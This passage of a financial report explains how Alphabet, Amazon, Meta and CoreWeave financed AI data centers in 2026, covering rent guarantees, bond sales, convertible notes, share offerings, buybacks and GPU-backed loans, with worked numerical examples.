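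The yields on Alphabet's November notes fit this explanation. Hong Kong keeps its currency at a nearly fixed rate to the US dollar, so borrowing in Hong Kong dollars carries little exchange-rate risk and should save little interest. Alphabet's ten-year Hong Kong dollar notes yielded 5.20%, not far below the 5.45% coupon on the ten-year US dollar notes it had sold in August. Its ten-year Singapore dollar notes yielded 3.40%, but the Singapore dollar can rise against the US dollar, which would make them more expensive to repay.

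A company with large sales abroad does not have to swap all its foreign-currency debt into dollars. At the end of June, Alphabet was using $23.8 billion of its foreign-currency debt, about half the total, to hedge the value of its foreign subsidiaries. If the euro rises by 10%, Alphabet's euro debt costs 10% more in dollars, but its European business is also worth more. On this part of its debt, Alphabet pays the low foreign coupon and can cover it from foreign income.

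### How Alphabet guarantees another company's rent

Alphabet guarantees rent that other companies owe, whereas Meta's promise at Hyperion covers the value of a campus that Meta itself will rent. Alphabet's guarantees are useful when a small developer's data center tenant is a young cloud company that lenders do not expect to survive a bad year.

Suppose the data center costs $2 billion, and the cloud company agrees to pay $250 million a year in rent for ten years. The developer has $500 million and wants to borrow the rest, repaying it in equal yearly payments over the lease. Lenders doubt the cloud company will pay, so they ask for 10% interest. The developer would then owe them $244 million a year, leaving $6 million of the annual rent to cover any problem. Most lenders would refuse to lend that much.

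Google then promises to pay the rent if the tenant does not. Lenders can rely on Alphabet's credit, so they accept 7%. The yearly payment falls to $214 million, which leaves the developer $36 million a year. The developer could also borrow more, because ten years of this rent can repay about $1.76 billion at 7%, compared with $1.54 billion at 10%. These rates are realistic for small developers. They match what Applied Digital paid before and after its borrowing costs fell, although that was for a different kind of deal.

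In return, the developer may give Google shares or warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. If Google has warrants on 10 million shares at $10 each and the share price rises to $18, it gains $80 million. If the price stays below $10, the warrants are worth nothing. The guarantee itself may raise the share price by making the project more likely to go ahead, and the warrants let Google share in any gain that results.

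The guarantees may also help Google win customers for its own AI chips, known as Tensor Processing Units, which it now sells as complete systems. Cloud companies are potential buyers, and a guarantee can help them find space for the systems.

### What Alphabet owes if the tenant fails

Alphabet's agreements run for up to 15 more years, and the most it could owe falls as tenants pay their rent. In the example, Google could owe $2.5 billion at the start but only $1.5 billion if the tenant failed after four years. Google's actual loss would depend on what it did with the building.

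After a default, Alphabet has the right to take over the lease and either use the building or sublet it. If Google needed the space, it would pay $250 million a year for a finished data center, which might be close to what it would have paid elsewhere. It would probably have to install its own chips, since a building lease does not normally include the tenant's equipment. If Google did not need the space but sublet it for $180 million a year, it would lose $70 million a year, or $420 million over the remaining six years. If it found no tenant, it would lose the full $1.5 billion.

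Alphabet can also end some guarantees early by making a termination payment, under specific conditions or after a set period. It may then receive shares or cash from the other companies, which would cover part of the cost. The $43.8 billion maximum is calculated without subtracting these receipts or any income Alphabet might earn from subletting.

The right to use the building is most valuable when a tenant fails because of its own mistakes while other companies are still short of computing power. But a young cloud company is more likely to fail when customers are paying less for computing. Google might then have enough data centers of its own, and any new tenant would pay a lower rent.

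Alphabet could afford to pay the full $43.8 billion. That is about three months of cash from its operations at the rate of the first half of 2026, and the payments would come due over years. The growth in the guarantees is more concerning, because the maximum grew to 2.6 times its size in six months, from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025.

Alphabet records the guarantees as credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether another company pays what it owes. It must therefore put their estimated value on its balance sheet, even if it is unlikely to have to pay. Meta records no liability for its Hyperion guarantee. Alphabet's recorded liability rose from $69 million to $815 million in the six months to the end of June, when it was less than 2% of the most Alphabet could have to pay. Alphabet reported only $77 million of losses on the contracts in those six months, so most of the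 increase probably came from new guarantees rather than from worsening finances at tenants it had already guaranteed.

That $815 million is an estimate based partly on assumptions about default rates. Young cloud companies have short track records, so their chance of failing over 15 years is hard to judge, and the true cost could be several times higher.

### Guaranteeing, renting or owning a data center

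Alphabet also rents data centers for its own use. At the end of June it had signed leases worth $85.2 billion that had not yet begun, about four times the $20.6 billion of lease liabilities on its balance sheet. These new leases start between 2026 and 2031 and last up to 26 years. Alphabet had also agreed to a short-term lease costing about $5.8 billion and guaranteed up to $7.6 billion of payments for power equipment.

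Alphabet's leases that had not yet begun and its data center guarantees together came to $129 billion, more than its long-term debt. Alphabet must pay the $85.2 billion in leases if the landlords deliver the buildings, but it will pay under the guarantees only if other companies default.

The table applies the three choices to the $2 billion data center in the example.

| | Google owns it | Google rents it | Google guarantees the rent |
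|---|---|---|---|
| Cash needed at the start | $2 billion | none | none |
| Yearly cost in normal times | running costs | $250 million plus running costs | none |
| When Google can use it | once it is built | once the lease begins | only if the tenant fails |
| On Google's balance sheet | the building and any loan | a lease liability once the lease begins | the guarantee's estimated value |
| If Google does not need it after four years | it can sell, perhaps at a loss | it owes $1.5 billion, less any rent from subletting | it owes nothing unless the tenant fails |

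A guarantee is the cheapest choice as long as the tenant pays, and it keeps the $2 billion out of Alphabet's capital expenditure when its free cash flow is already negative. But it gives Google no computing power in the meantime, so it cannot replace the data centers Google needs for its own services. Google also gives up most of the gain if the building rises in value, apart from any shares or warrants it receives.

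Outsiders cannot easily judge how well Alphabet has spread this risk. In its note on the guarantees, Alphabet identifies the other companies only as "certain third parties" and does not disclose how much of the $43.8 billion depends on any one tenant. If a few young cloud companies account for most of it, a single failure could leave Alphabet paying the rent on several data centers.

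## Amazon, the largest corporate borrower of the year

Amazon sold more bonds in 2026 than any other company. By late October it was the fourth-largest issuer in the world, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy and ahead of France and the United Kingdom, according to Bloomberg data cited by 董. The ranking omits the US government, which borrows far more than any company, so it probably excludes most of the debt that governments sell at regular auctions. The German and Italian totals include bonds from state-backed agencies, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026).

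Brill, the Invesco manager, puts Amazon's borrowing by late November at $63 billion in dollars and about $36 billion in foreign currencies. Amazon priced another $13 billion of notes on December 1, bringing the total to about $112 billion. Brill puts Alphabet's borrowing at about $80 billion, excluding the roughly $13 billion of bonds it sold in November.

### The 2026 bond sales

| Date | Amount | Approximate value in US dollars | Terms |
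|---|---|---|---|
| March 10 | $37 billion | $37 billion | 19 parts, counting the euro bonds |
| March 11 | €14.5 billion | $16.8 billion | sold with the dollar bonds |
| June | C$14 billion | $10 billion | five parts |
| July 7 | $25 billion | $25 billion | eight parts, due 2029 to 2066 |
| May and September | Swiss francs and sterling | $9 billion together | Amazon's first sterling bonds |
| December 1 | $13 billion | $13 billion | 0.75%, due 2030, convertible into shares |

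The March figures come from IFR's *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever* (2026), the June figures from Asianet Newsable (2026), and the July terms from The Next Web's *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn* (2026). The $9 billion is Brill's foreign-currency total minus the euro and Canadian dollar sales.

The March sale raised the equivalent of $53.8 billion in two days, breaking Verizon's 2013 corporate record of $49 billion. Amazon sold the bonds during a war in the Middle East that had sharply slowed global debt markets, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). Even so, US investment-grade bond sales reached $115 billion that week, just short of the 2020 record, according to Bloomberg's *From Amazon to Airbnb, US Blue-Chip Bond Sales Flirt With Record* (2026).

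Amazon borrowed much more than its cash shortfall of $42.4 billion in the year to September, partly because free cash flow excludes purchases of stakes in other companies. IFR reports that Amazon needed money in March for a large stake in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The Next Web's *Amazon takes on $17.5 billion in new debt* (2026) puts that investment at $50 billion. If Amazon pays it all in cash, the stake and the shortfall total about $92 billion, close to the $99 billion of bonds in Brill's tally. A large part of the debt may therefore pay for OpenAI shares rather than data centers.

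In July Amazon told bankers that it did not plan to borrow again in 2026. AskFuzz (2026), an automated summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes only Amazon's dollar borrowing as complete. The September sterling sale is consistent with AskFuzz's account, but the December dollar notes are not. Later in July, Amazon raised its spending plan for the year by $20 billion, which may explain why it borrowed again.

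### What the 0.75% notes really cost

Amazon pays only 0.75% interest on the December notes because holders can exchange them for shares. Each $1,000 of notes converts into 2.9306 shares, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Prices $13 Billion of 0.75% Convertible Senior Notes Due 2030* (2026). That works out to $341.23 a share, 30% above the share price on the day of the sale. If the shares rise to $400, the holder can exchange $1,000 of notes for shares worth $1,172. If the shares stay below $341.23, the holder gets $1,000 back in January 2030, having earned very little interest.

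If all holders converted, Amazon might have to issue about 38 million shares, which would leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. To limit this dilution, Amazon is spending about $1.4 billion of the proceeds on capped calls. In a typical capped call, banks compensate the company for a rise in its share price above the conversion price, but only up to a cap.

The capped calls raise the cost of the notes well above the coupon. After paying for them and for the banks' fees, Amazon keeps about $11.6 billion. It must pay $97.5 million of interest a year and, unless holders convert, repay $13 billion after a little more than three years, which works out to a cost of about 4.6% a year. Rates on the ordinary bonds Microsoft sold in November ranged from 4.85% to 6.35%, according to ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры*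 (2026). The convertible notes probably save Amazon a little money, but shareholders give up part of the gain if the share price rises above the cap.

### The $80 billion credit line

At the end of October, Amazon disclosed that it had arranged to borrow up to $80 billion against the value of hardware it buys. The arrangement, which ServerNews calls a credit line, is narrower than an ordinary one.

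With a committed credit line, lenders promise to lend up to a set amount whenever the borrower asks during a set period. The borrower pays interest only on what it draws, and usually a small fee on the rest. A company with an undrawn $15 billion line and a 0.05% annual fee would pay $7.5 million a year. If it drew $4 billion at 5%, it would pay $200 million a year in interest, and the fee on the remaining $11 billion would be $5.5 million. The fee is a form of insurance, because the company can still borrow if bond investors stop buying.

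Amazon already had two ordinary credit lines at the end of September, one of $15 billion and one of $5 billion. Both are unsecured, and because they are revolving, Amazon can borrow, repay and borrow again.

Amazon can use the $80 billion arrangement only to pay for deliveries of equipment for its technology infrastructure. It has the option to draw on the arrangement between early 2027 and the third quarter of 2028, according to 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)继续为AI支出输血* (2026). The amount available is capped at $80 billion and depends on how much Amazon orders, when and at what price. Borrowing the full amount evenly over those seven quarters would give Amazon about $11.4 billion a quarter, or 15% of what it spent on property and equipment in the summer of 2026.

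In return, the lenders get a claim on some of the hardware, although Amazon's filing does not specify which. 中财网's *亚马逊拓展融资工具 设立最高800亿美元硬件担保融资安排* (2026) compares the arrangement to a car loan. Amazon's bondholders have no collateral. If Amazon borrowed $10 billion against servers and defaulted when they were worth $4 billion, the hardware lenders would take the $4 billion. To recover the remaining $6 billion, they would normally share Amazon's other assets with the bondholders. Amazon is very unlikely to default soon, but the more it borrows against hardware, the less its bondholders could recover if it did.

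Neither ServerNews nor 金融界 names the lenders or gives the interest rate. A $17.5 billion bank loan that Amazon arranged in June gives some idea of what banks charge it. Citigroup led a group of more than a dozen banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, HSBC and Wells Fargo. Amazon could draw the money until the end of September and has three years to repay each withdrawal. Depending on its credit rating, it pays 0.625 to 0.875 percentage points above the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, a benchmark for overnight loans backed by US government debt. On the full $17.5 billion, that margin comes to between $109 million and $153 million a year. Unlike the June loan, the new loans are backed by hardware, but chips lose value quickly, so the new loans may not be cheaper.

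Counting promised loans can inflate totals of what companies have borrowed. Data Centre Dynamics, cited by ServerNews, counted more than $131 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle planned to raise within a week. That figure includes $80 billion that lenders had promised Amazon, but which Amazon had not borrowed and may never need. Without it, the total is about $52 billion.

### How a large sale moves prices

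Investors can buy Amazon's older bonds from other investors on any working day, so a new bond usually has to yield slightly more. That extra yield is called the new-issue concession. For example, if Amazon's ten-year bonds trade at a yield of 5.20% and it sells $5 billion of new ones at 5.30%, the concession is 10 basis points, which costs Amazon $5 million a year, or $50 million over the life of the bonds.

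The full effect of the sale may be larger than the concession. Investors who expect a big sale often sell older bonds to make room for the new ones. If this selling raises the yield on Amazon's older bonds from 5.12% to 5.20%, and the new bonds then yield 5.30%, bankers would report a concession of 10 basis points, but the new bonds would cost Amazon 18 basis points more than without the extra supply. Owners of the older bonds would also lose about 0.6% of the bonds' value. The same selling can lower the prices of other technology companies' bonds, since many funds limit how much they lend to one industry.

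In July, Amazon surprised investors with a $25 billion bond sale and offered extra yield to attract buyers, according to Gerut (2026), in *Amazon’s $25 billion ‘surprise’ bond sale dangled extra yield*. AskFuzz reports that other technology companies' bonds fell in price. Orders for Amazon's bonds reached nearly $62 billion, then fell by about a third to about $41 billion when the banks lowered the yield by reducing the spread, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon launches $25B bond sale to fund AI infrastructure* (2026).

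Demand had been stronger in March, when investors placed $126 billion of orders, according to Oninvest's *Amazon has launched the largest bond offering in history*. If that figure covers only the dollar bonds, it was 3.4 times the amount on sale, compared with 2.5 times at the peak in July. Amazon's business had not weakened in those four months, so the large supply of AI debt explains the fall better than doubts about whether Amazon can repay it.

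By October some investors had stopped buying AI bonds. Others wanted higher yields because they feared the borrowers were overspending and did not know when AI would become profitable. Data center developers were paying up to 10% on high-yield bonds. The yield on bonds CoreWeave had sold at 9.67% jumped to 15%, according to ServerNews. The cost of insuring against a default by Meta or Oracle also rose sharply.

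### Why the average spread stayed low

The broad market was much calmer. US companies sold $1.9 trillion of bonds between January and August, almost 30% more than a year earlier, according to figures from the industry group SIFMA that Brill cites, but the average investment-grade spread was still below 80 basis points at the end of November. Brill concludes that the extra supply has not affected the broader market. Investment-grade yields were also high, near the 80th percentile of their range over the past decade. This helped because many insurers and pension funds care more about a bond's total return than about its spread over government debt.

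The average spread can stay low even if spreads rise sharply for AI companies such as Meta. Suppose AI companies make up a tenth of an index, and their spreads, the extra interest they pay compared with the US government, rise by 50 basis points. If spreads stay the same for the other companies, such as airlines and food companies, the average rises by only 5 basis points.

AI borrowing could also raise costs for everyone without changing companies' spreads. If technology companies compete with governments for the same savings, government yields may rise, and all companies would then pay more to borrow. Johanna Chua, an economist at Citi, said in October that central banks were beginning to see AI investment push up the neutral interest rate, the rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. Data center borrowers added twice as much to the year's increase in bond sales as governments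 did, which fits Chua's argument. But high oil prices, inflation and large government deficits were also pushing yields up, so AI's share of the rise is hard to isolate.

The share of corporate bond sales from banks and other financial companies fell to its lowest level in at least ten years, which may have left some room for the new borrowers. Five of the ten largest corporate issuers in the United States were technology companies. Brill expects investors to get better prices as more borrowers compete for money, and Invesco is holding back some cash for that. This weakens the case that the low average spread proves the market can absorb any amount of AI debt.

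### $883 billion of commitments

Amazon's bonds are a small part of what it has agreed to pay. 金融界 reports that its total commitments reached $883 billion at the end of September, up 36% in three months and more than double the total a year earlier. These include debt and interest, leases that have not yet begun, and orders for property and equipment.

At the end of 2025, Amazon had $96.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun and $84.8 billion of unconditional purchase obligations, according to its note on *Commitments and Contingencies*. A company must normally pay for unconditional purchases even if it no longer needs them. The figures leave out most routine orders, which Amazon can generally cancel. About 64% of the lease payments are due after 2030, while almost a quarter of the purchase obligations were due in 2026. Amazon also rents warehouses and offices, so some of these commitments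 are unrelated to AI.

Amazon's commitments grew by about $234 billion in the summer of 2026. In those three months it sold $25 billion of dollar bonds and no more than about $9 billion of sterling bonds, and it could draw up to $17.5 billion from its bank loan. At 5.5% interest and an average bond term of 15 years, this new debt would add roughly $80 billion to its commitments, including interest, so most of the increase must have come from leases, equipment orders and other contracts.

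The $883 billion equals more than five years of Amazon's operating cash flow at the current rate, though Amazon will pay much of it over decades. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company could fund its plans and that Amazon Web Services would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, according to 鲍. At that rate, the unit's annual sales would rise from $184 billion to more than $360 billion. If growth is much slower, Amazon will still owe the rent and most of the equipment payments, with less revenue to cover them.

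### Why Amazon mostly uses its own bonds

Amazon has largely avoided joint ventures like Meta's, but it rents from developers that borrow against its leases, such as Cipher in West Texas.

Amazon probably borrowed directly, rather than through a separate entity as Meta did for its Hyperion data center, mainly because it was cheaper. Hyperion's lenders wanted a spread 127 basis points wider than Meta paid on its own 30-year notes that month. At a similar premium, the $25 billion Amazon raised in July would have cost it about $318 million more a year. A separate entity would have kept the debt off Amazon's balance sheet, but rating agencies count many such commitments anyway, and a guarantee like Meta's would have left Amazon with much of the risk.

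Amazon's own bonds are also quicker to arrange than a venture like Hyperion, which takes a set of contracts for one campus. In March, Amazon raised almost twice as much as Hyperion's owners borrowed, and it can spend the money on any project. It also keeps the whole gain if its data centers rise in value.

Each debt sale adds to the supply that investors must absorb, so heavy borrowing becomes less attractive over time. Amazon has begun to look for other ways to raise money. In the autumn it discussed moving about $8 billion of Nvidia chips to a special purpose vehicle and renting them back, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in ServerNews' *Amazon отдаст инвесторам ИИ-чипы на $8 млрд и тут же арендует их* (2026). That is less than 4% of Amazon's planned spending for 2026. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon Web Services, said at the end of October that Amazon was working with partners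 on how to "balance some of this cash flow" while it expands.

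## New shares as a source of money for data centers

By early November 2026, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had sold or planned to sell about $152 billion of new shares, not counting another $60 billion that Meta may sell from 2027.

In June Alphabet set out to raise $80 billion in a share deal and increased it to about $85 billion because demand was strong, making it the largest such deal ever, according to Capital Brief. About $18 billion came from Class A and Class C shares, according to AskFuzz. The $12.4 billion of stock Alphabet sold between July and September was probably part of the same plan.

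ServerNews reports that Oracle had completed a $20 billion share sale by early November and was selling another $10 billion of shares alongside its $10 billion of notes. The three sales add up to the $40 billion Oracle planned to raise in its 2027 financial year. The same report lists only debt for Amazon and Microsoft. Amazon's convertible notes followed a month later and may never become shares.

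### What Meta has sold so far

On October 26 Meta launched a plan to raise up to $95 billion by selling new shares. By the end of the day it had increased the ordinary shares on offer from $22.5 billion to $25 billion, bringing the total to $97.5 billion. Telecompaper's *Meta announces plans to sell nearly USD 100 bln in new shares* divides the total into $37.5 billion of immediate sales and $60 billion that may follow.

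| Part of the plan | Amount | Status in early December 2026 | When Meta gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A shares | $25 billion | sold to investors at $625 each | by November 19, 2027 |
| Preferred shares that convert in 2029 | $12.5 billion | sold to investors | when the sale closed |
| Class C shares | up to $60 billion | no agreement with any bank | not before 2027 |

EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026) gives the terms of the Class A sale. IANS's *Meta outlines $95 billion AI financing plan* (2026) reports that Meta had not entered into any agreement for the Class C shares. Meta had therefore sold less than 40% of the $97.5 billion, and only the $12.5 billion from the preferred shares was due in 2026.

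### When the money arrives, and who bears the price risk

In an ordinary share offering, a company sells new shares at a fixed price on one day and receives the cash within days. Investors bear any later fall in the price.

Meta sold Class A shares through a forward sale, which sets the price now but delays payment to Meta. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs agreed to supply 40 million shares, which they could borrow from other owners, and investors paid $625 for each. Meta will later deliver 40 million new shares to the banks and receive about $24.9 billion, though in most forward sales interest and dividends change the final amount slightly. If Meta's shares are worth $500 by then, it still receives about $24.9 billion and the investors have lost $5 billion, while at $800 Meta has missed out on about $7 billion.

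The delay suits a company that expects to need money later. Meta still had $82.45 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of September, according to *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI expansion*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The delay also means that existing shareholders' stakes are not diluted until Meta delivers the new stock.

The preferred shares bring in cash at once. Meta sold 250 million depositary shares at $50 each, according to 东方财富网's *Meta普通股发行规模上调至250亿美元，此前为225亿美元* (2026). Each represents one-twentieth of a preferred share, so a preferred share cost $1,000. Deutscher's *Meta to sell up to $95B in stock to finance AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that all the preferred shares will convert into ordinary shares on August 15, 2029. The banks had an option to buy another 37.5 million depositary shares, worth almost $1.9 billion.

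Preferred shares of this kind usually pay a fixed dividend until they convert into ordinary shares. The number of ordinary shares the holder receives depends on their price at that time. For example, a $1,000 preferred share might convert into 1.6 ordinary shares if the price is $625 or less, and into 1.28 if it is $781.25 or more. Between those prices, the holder gets $1,000 worth of ordinary shares.

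- At $500 a share, the holder's 1.6 shares are worth $800.
- At $700, the holder receives about 1.43 shares, worth $1,000.
- At $1,000, the 1.28 shares are worth $1,280.

Holders of Meta's preferred shares bear the full loss if Meta's share price falls but get none of the first 25% of any rise. They accept this in return for the dividend. Amazon's noteholders are safer because they can ask for their money back if Amazon's share price stays low, while Meta's preferred shareholders must take shares.

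Meta plans to sell the Class C shares "at the market", meaning gradually on the stock exchange at the current price. A company usually gets the cash within days of each sale, but it bears the risk that the price will fall before it sells the remaining shares. In January 2027 Meta will give its shareholders one Class C share for each share they own, much like a two-for-one split. Meta's share price was $630.99 on November 30, according to InsiderPost's *Olivan Javier filed a notice of share sale; launch of Muse Charm* (2026), so each share would be worth about $315 afterward. At that price, Meta would have to sell about 190 million Class C shares to raise $60 billion. If the price fell to $250, it would have to sell 240 million or raise less money.

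### Why the new Class C shares have no votes

Class C shares let Meta raise money without reducing anyone's voting power, including that of its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. A committee of independent directors recommended the new class. Zuckerberg's holding companies have 56.1% of the votes, so they could approve it without other shareholders, and did so on October 20, according to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026).

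The October sale posed little threat to Zuckerberg's control of Meta. His Class B shares carry ten votes each, so 40 million new Class A shares reduce his share of the votes only from 56.1% to about 55.7%. Class C shares matter more if Meta expects to keep selling stock for years.

Class C shares also let Zuckerberg sell some of his own stake without losing votes. Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026) allows him to freely sell 20% of the Class C shares he receives. His holding companies own 316 million shares, so he could sell at least 63 million Class C shares this way, worth about $20 billion. If he sold them in 2027, he would compete with Meta for the same buyers. He can generally sell the other 80% only if he also gives up votes, but that restriction lifts gradually over at least eight years if he keeps a full-time leading role.

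### How much of the company existing shareholders give up

Once Meta delivers the 40 million new shares, someone who owned 1% of the company before the sale and keeps the same number of shares will own 0.985%. Meta earned $9.86 billion in the third quarter, or $3.83 a share, according to Who Reports Today's *Meta Platforms (META) earnings date & Q3 2026 results* (2026), which implies about 2.574 billion shares before the new ones are delivered. A 1% holding was therefore 25.74 million shares, and the total will rise to 2.614 billion.

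If the preferred shares convert at $625, they will add 20 million shares, and the holding will fall to 0.977%. Raising the last $60 billion at the November 30 price would mean issuing the equivalent of 95 million of today's shares, which would reduce the holding to 0.943%. The full plan would therefore reduce existing shareholders' claim on Meta's profits by a little under 6%.

Because Meta receives cash for the new shares, this dilution causes existing shareholders an immediate loss only if the shares sell for less than they are worth. The $625 price was 2.7% below the last close before the announcement, a discount of about $17 a share. The discount totals roughly $690 million, or 27 cents for each existing share.

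The timing of the sale cost shareholders more than the discount did. Meta's shares traded at $707.20 on October 19, two days before it reported results (Griffin, 2026, *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ:META) COO Javier Olivan Sells 946 Shares of Stock*). At that price, Meta could have raised $25 billion by selling about 35 million shares instead of 40 million.

### Are new shares cheaper than bonds?

New shares would cost Meta far less cash each year than debt. Meta (2026) declared a dividend of $0.525 a share in February. Four such payments a year on 40 million shares would cost $84 million. Interest on $25 billion borrowed at 7.5%, the highest yield on Meta's November dollar bonds, would be $1.875 billion a year.

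But new shareholders also own part of the profit that Meta doesn't pay out. To compare the full costs of shares and bonds, let *P* be Meta's yearly profit before any interest on the $25 billion. Existing shareholders lose 40 / 2,614 of *P*, or 1.53%, to the new shares. Interest reduces a company's tax bill, so at Meta's third-quarter tax rate of 24% the bonds would cost existing shareholders about $1.4 billion a year. The two costs are equal when *P* is about $93 billion.

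| Meta's yearly profit | Yearly cost of new shares to existing shareholders | Yearly cost of bonds, after tax |
|---|---|---|
| $39 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.4 billion |
| $74 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.4 billion |
| $93 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |
| $150 billion | $2.3 billion | $1.4 billion |

The first row is four times Meta's profit in the third quarter, which was unusually weak. General and administrative costs more than quadrupled from a year earlier, to $14.9 billion. If those costs had not risen, yearly profit at that quarter's rate would have been about $74 billion, as in the second row. Shares are still slightly cheaper in that row, because investors paid about 22 times that yearly profit per share.

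New shares would lose this advantage within two years if Meta's profit grew by 15% a year from $74 billion. Once profit passed $93 billion, the shares would cost existing shareholders more than the bonds, and that cost would keep rising with profit, with no end date. The bonds would cost the same each year until Meta repaid the $25 billion. Bonds would therefore be better than new shares for existing shareholders if the AI spending succeeded, but worse if it failed.

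### Why a profitable company sells shares

Meta is investing more than its profits can pay for. Borrowing the whole $97.5 billion would have raised its debt from about $109 billion after the November bond sales to more than $200 billion. At 7.5%, the extra debt would have added $7.3 billion a year in interest. Meta could easily have lost its AA- rating as a result, and would then have had to pay more interest on later bonds.

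Shares also have no repayment date. If the AI business takes ten years to pay off instead of five, Meta will not have to find new lenders for this money in the meantime. A company can cut its ordinary dividend in a bad year without defaulting.

Companies often sell shares when the price is high, since they then give up less of the business for the same money. Alphabet's sale in June may have encouraged Meta by showing how much stock investors would buy. Capital Brief reported that Meta was already considering a sale that week, although a Meta spokesperson called this "pure speculation", according to AskFuzz. When Meta sold shares in October, its share price had just fallen about 9% from its October 19 level. Meta probably sold because it wanted the money and expected to need more, since a company that only wanted a good price could have waited.

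### How shareholders and lenders reacted

Investors ordered about five times as many Class A shares as Meta was selling, according to 金融界's *Meta(META.US)250亿美元股票发行获约5倍超额认购 拟总计筹资980亿美元加码AI* (2026). More than half of the shares went to long-term investors and existing shareholders, and the 15 largest buyers took about 70%. Some shareholders may have bought partly to keep their percentage stakes from shrinking.

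The share price fell by as much as 1.4% the next day, to $621.47, so new investors briefly had a small loss. By the end of November it was about 1% above the sale price. That is a mild reaction to such a large sale, but the price had already fallen before the announcement, and the $60 billion of Class C shares is still to come. KSL reports that analysts at the investment bank William Blair expected shareholders to keep questioning how Meta would pay for its plans, although the analysts believed its AI business would eventually make money.

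Among the possible buyers, the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom expressed interest in buying up to $5 billion of the shares between them, but did not commit to it. KSL notes concerns about such circular financing, in which suppliers help a big customer pay for their own products. The $5 billion is small compared with Meta's capital expenditure, which reached $34.9 billion in the third quarter alone. But if the chipmakers did buy, a fall in demand for AI would hurt both their sales and the value of their Meta shares.

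Lenders should welcome a share sale because shareholders absorb losses before lenders do. Even so, S&P lowered Meta's outlook four days after the sale was launched, and bond investors demanded much wider spreads in November than in April. Spreads might have been wider still without the new shares. But most of the $97.5 billion was still only planned, and Meta's need for so much money gave lenders reason to worry about its future borrowing.

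### The end of large share buybacks

In a buyback, the opposite of a share sale, a company buys its own shares and usually cancels them, so each remaining shareholder owns a larger part of the business. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle spent a record $48 billion on buybacks in the last quarter of 2021, according to 硅谷101's *“消失”的万亿债务* (2026). They spent $12.9 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $4.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

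By August 2026, Microsoft was the only one of the five companies still buying back its own shares. Alphabet had stopped at the start of the year, a few months before its record share sale, and Meta had bought back none for three quarters. Oracle spent less than $100 million on buybacks in its last financial year. Amazon had bought back no shares since the middle of 2022, so AI spending in 2026 cannot explain all of the decline in buybacks.

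The five companies were keeping $43 billion more a quarter than at the 2021 peak, or about $174 billion more a year. That is more than the $152 billion of shares that Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had sold or planned to sell by early November, and more than a fifth of the $777 billion that analysts expected the five to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. The comparison overstates the normal saving because the 2021 peak was the highest quarter on record.

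Stopping buybacks is easier than selling shares because a company needs no buyers and pays no fees. But buybacks can't be cut below zero, and the companies have only $4.6 billion a quarter left to cut. They must fund the next increase in spending with higher profits, more debt or new shares.

The change may also drive away some shareholders. Many funds bought shares in these companies because the companies had little net debt and returned cash through buybacks, 硅谷101 reports, and those funds may now sell or expect a higher return. If they sell, the share price will fall, and Meta will have to issue more Class C shares to raise its $60 billion.

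## Private loans secured on AI chips, and Nvidia's guarantees

Smaller cloud companies cannot raise money as cheaply as Meta or Alphabet. Bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, yielded 15% in October 2026. In March, however, CoreWeave had arranged to borrow up to $8.5 billion at about 5.9% by pledging as collateral its chips and a contract under which Meta pays to use them.

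### How a loan against chips works

Suppose a cloud company sets up a special purpose vehicle to buy $100 million of chips. The cloud company puts in $20 million, and lenders agree to lend the other $80 million at 9% interest. Because the chips arrive in batches, the lenders advance the money in stages, through what is called a delayed draw term loan. When half the chips are running, the vehicle may have borrowed $40 million. It pays interest on that amount and a small fee on the $40 million it hasn't yet borrowed.

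A customer has agreed to pay $35 million a year for five years, whether or not it uses the chips. Electricity, space and staff cost $5 million a year, which leaves $30 million. If the vehicle repays $16 million of the loan each year, its payments to the lenders, including interest, are $23.2 million in the first year and $17.4 million in the last. The cloud company keeps what is left, about $48 million over the five years, and still owns the used chips.

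The lenders depend first on the customer's payments. If the customer stops paying, the lenders can take the chips and sell them or rent them to someone else. Many of these loans are non-recourse, so the lenders generally have no claim on the cloud company's other property.

### CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan

CoreWeave's March loan follows this pattern on a much larger scale. CoreWeave could borrow about $7.5 billion at first and the other $1 billion once the equipment was running steadily, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Lands $8.5 Billion GPU-Backed Financing in Latest AI Deal* (2026). Part of the loan has a fixed rate of about 5.9%, and the rest has a floating rate of 2.25 percentage points over the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR). Both parts are due in March 2032.

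The collateral consists of chips, related equipment and the customer contract. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reports that the customer is Meta and that its contracts with CoreWeave are worth at least $19 billion. If CoreWeave drew the full $8.5 billion and repaid it in six equal yearly payments, it would pay about $1.7 billion a year, or $10.3 billion in total, including interest. Meta's payments would exceed that total by at least $8.7 billion, but CoreWeave also has to pay to run the data centers.

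Moody's rated the loan A3, three steps below its rating of Meta, and the rating agency DBRS rated it A (low). Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that worked on the deal, describes the loan as the first investment-grade loan secured on such equipment and a customer contract. The loan is non-recourse, according to Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Secures $8.5B for AI Cloud Expansion*, so the ratings depend more on Meta's promise to pay than on CoreWeave's general finances.

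CoreWeave paid considerably more when it borrowed against weaker or shorter contracts.

| Loan | Amount | Margin over SOFR | Due | Customer contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $8.5 billion | 2.25 points | March 2032 | Meta |
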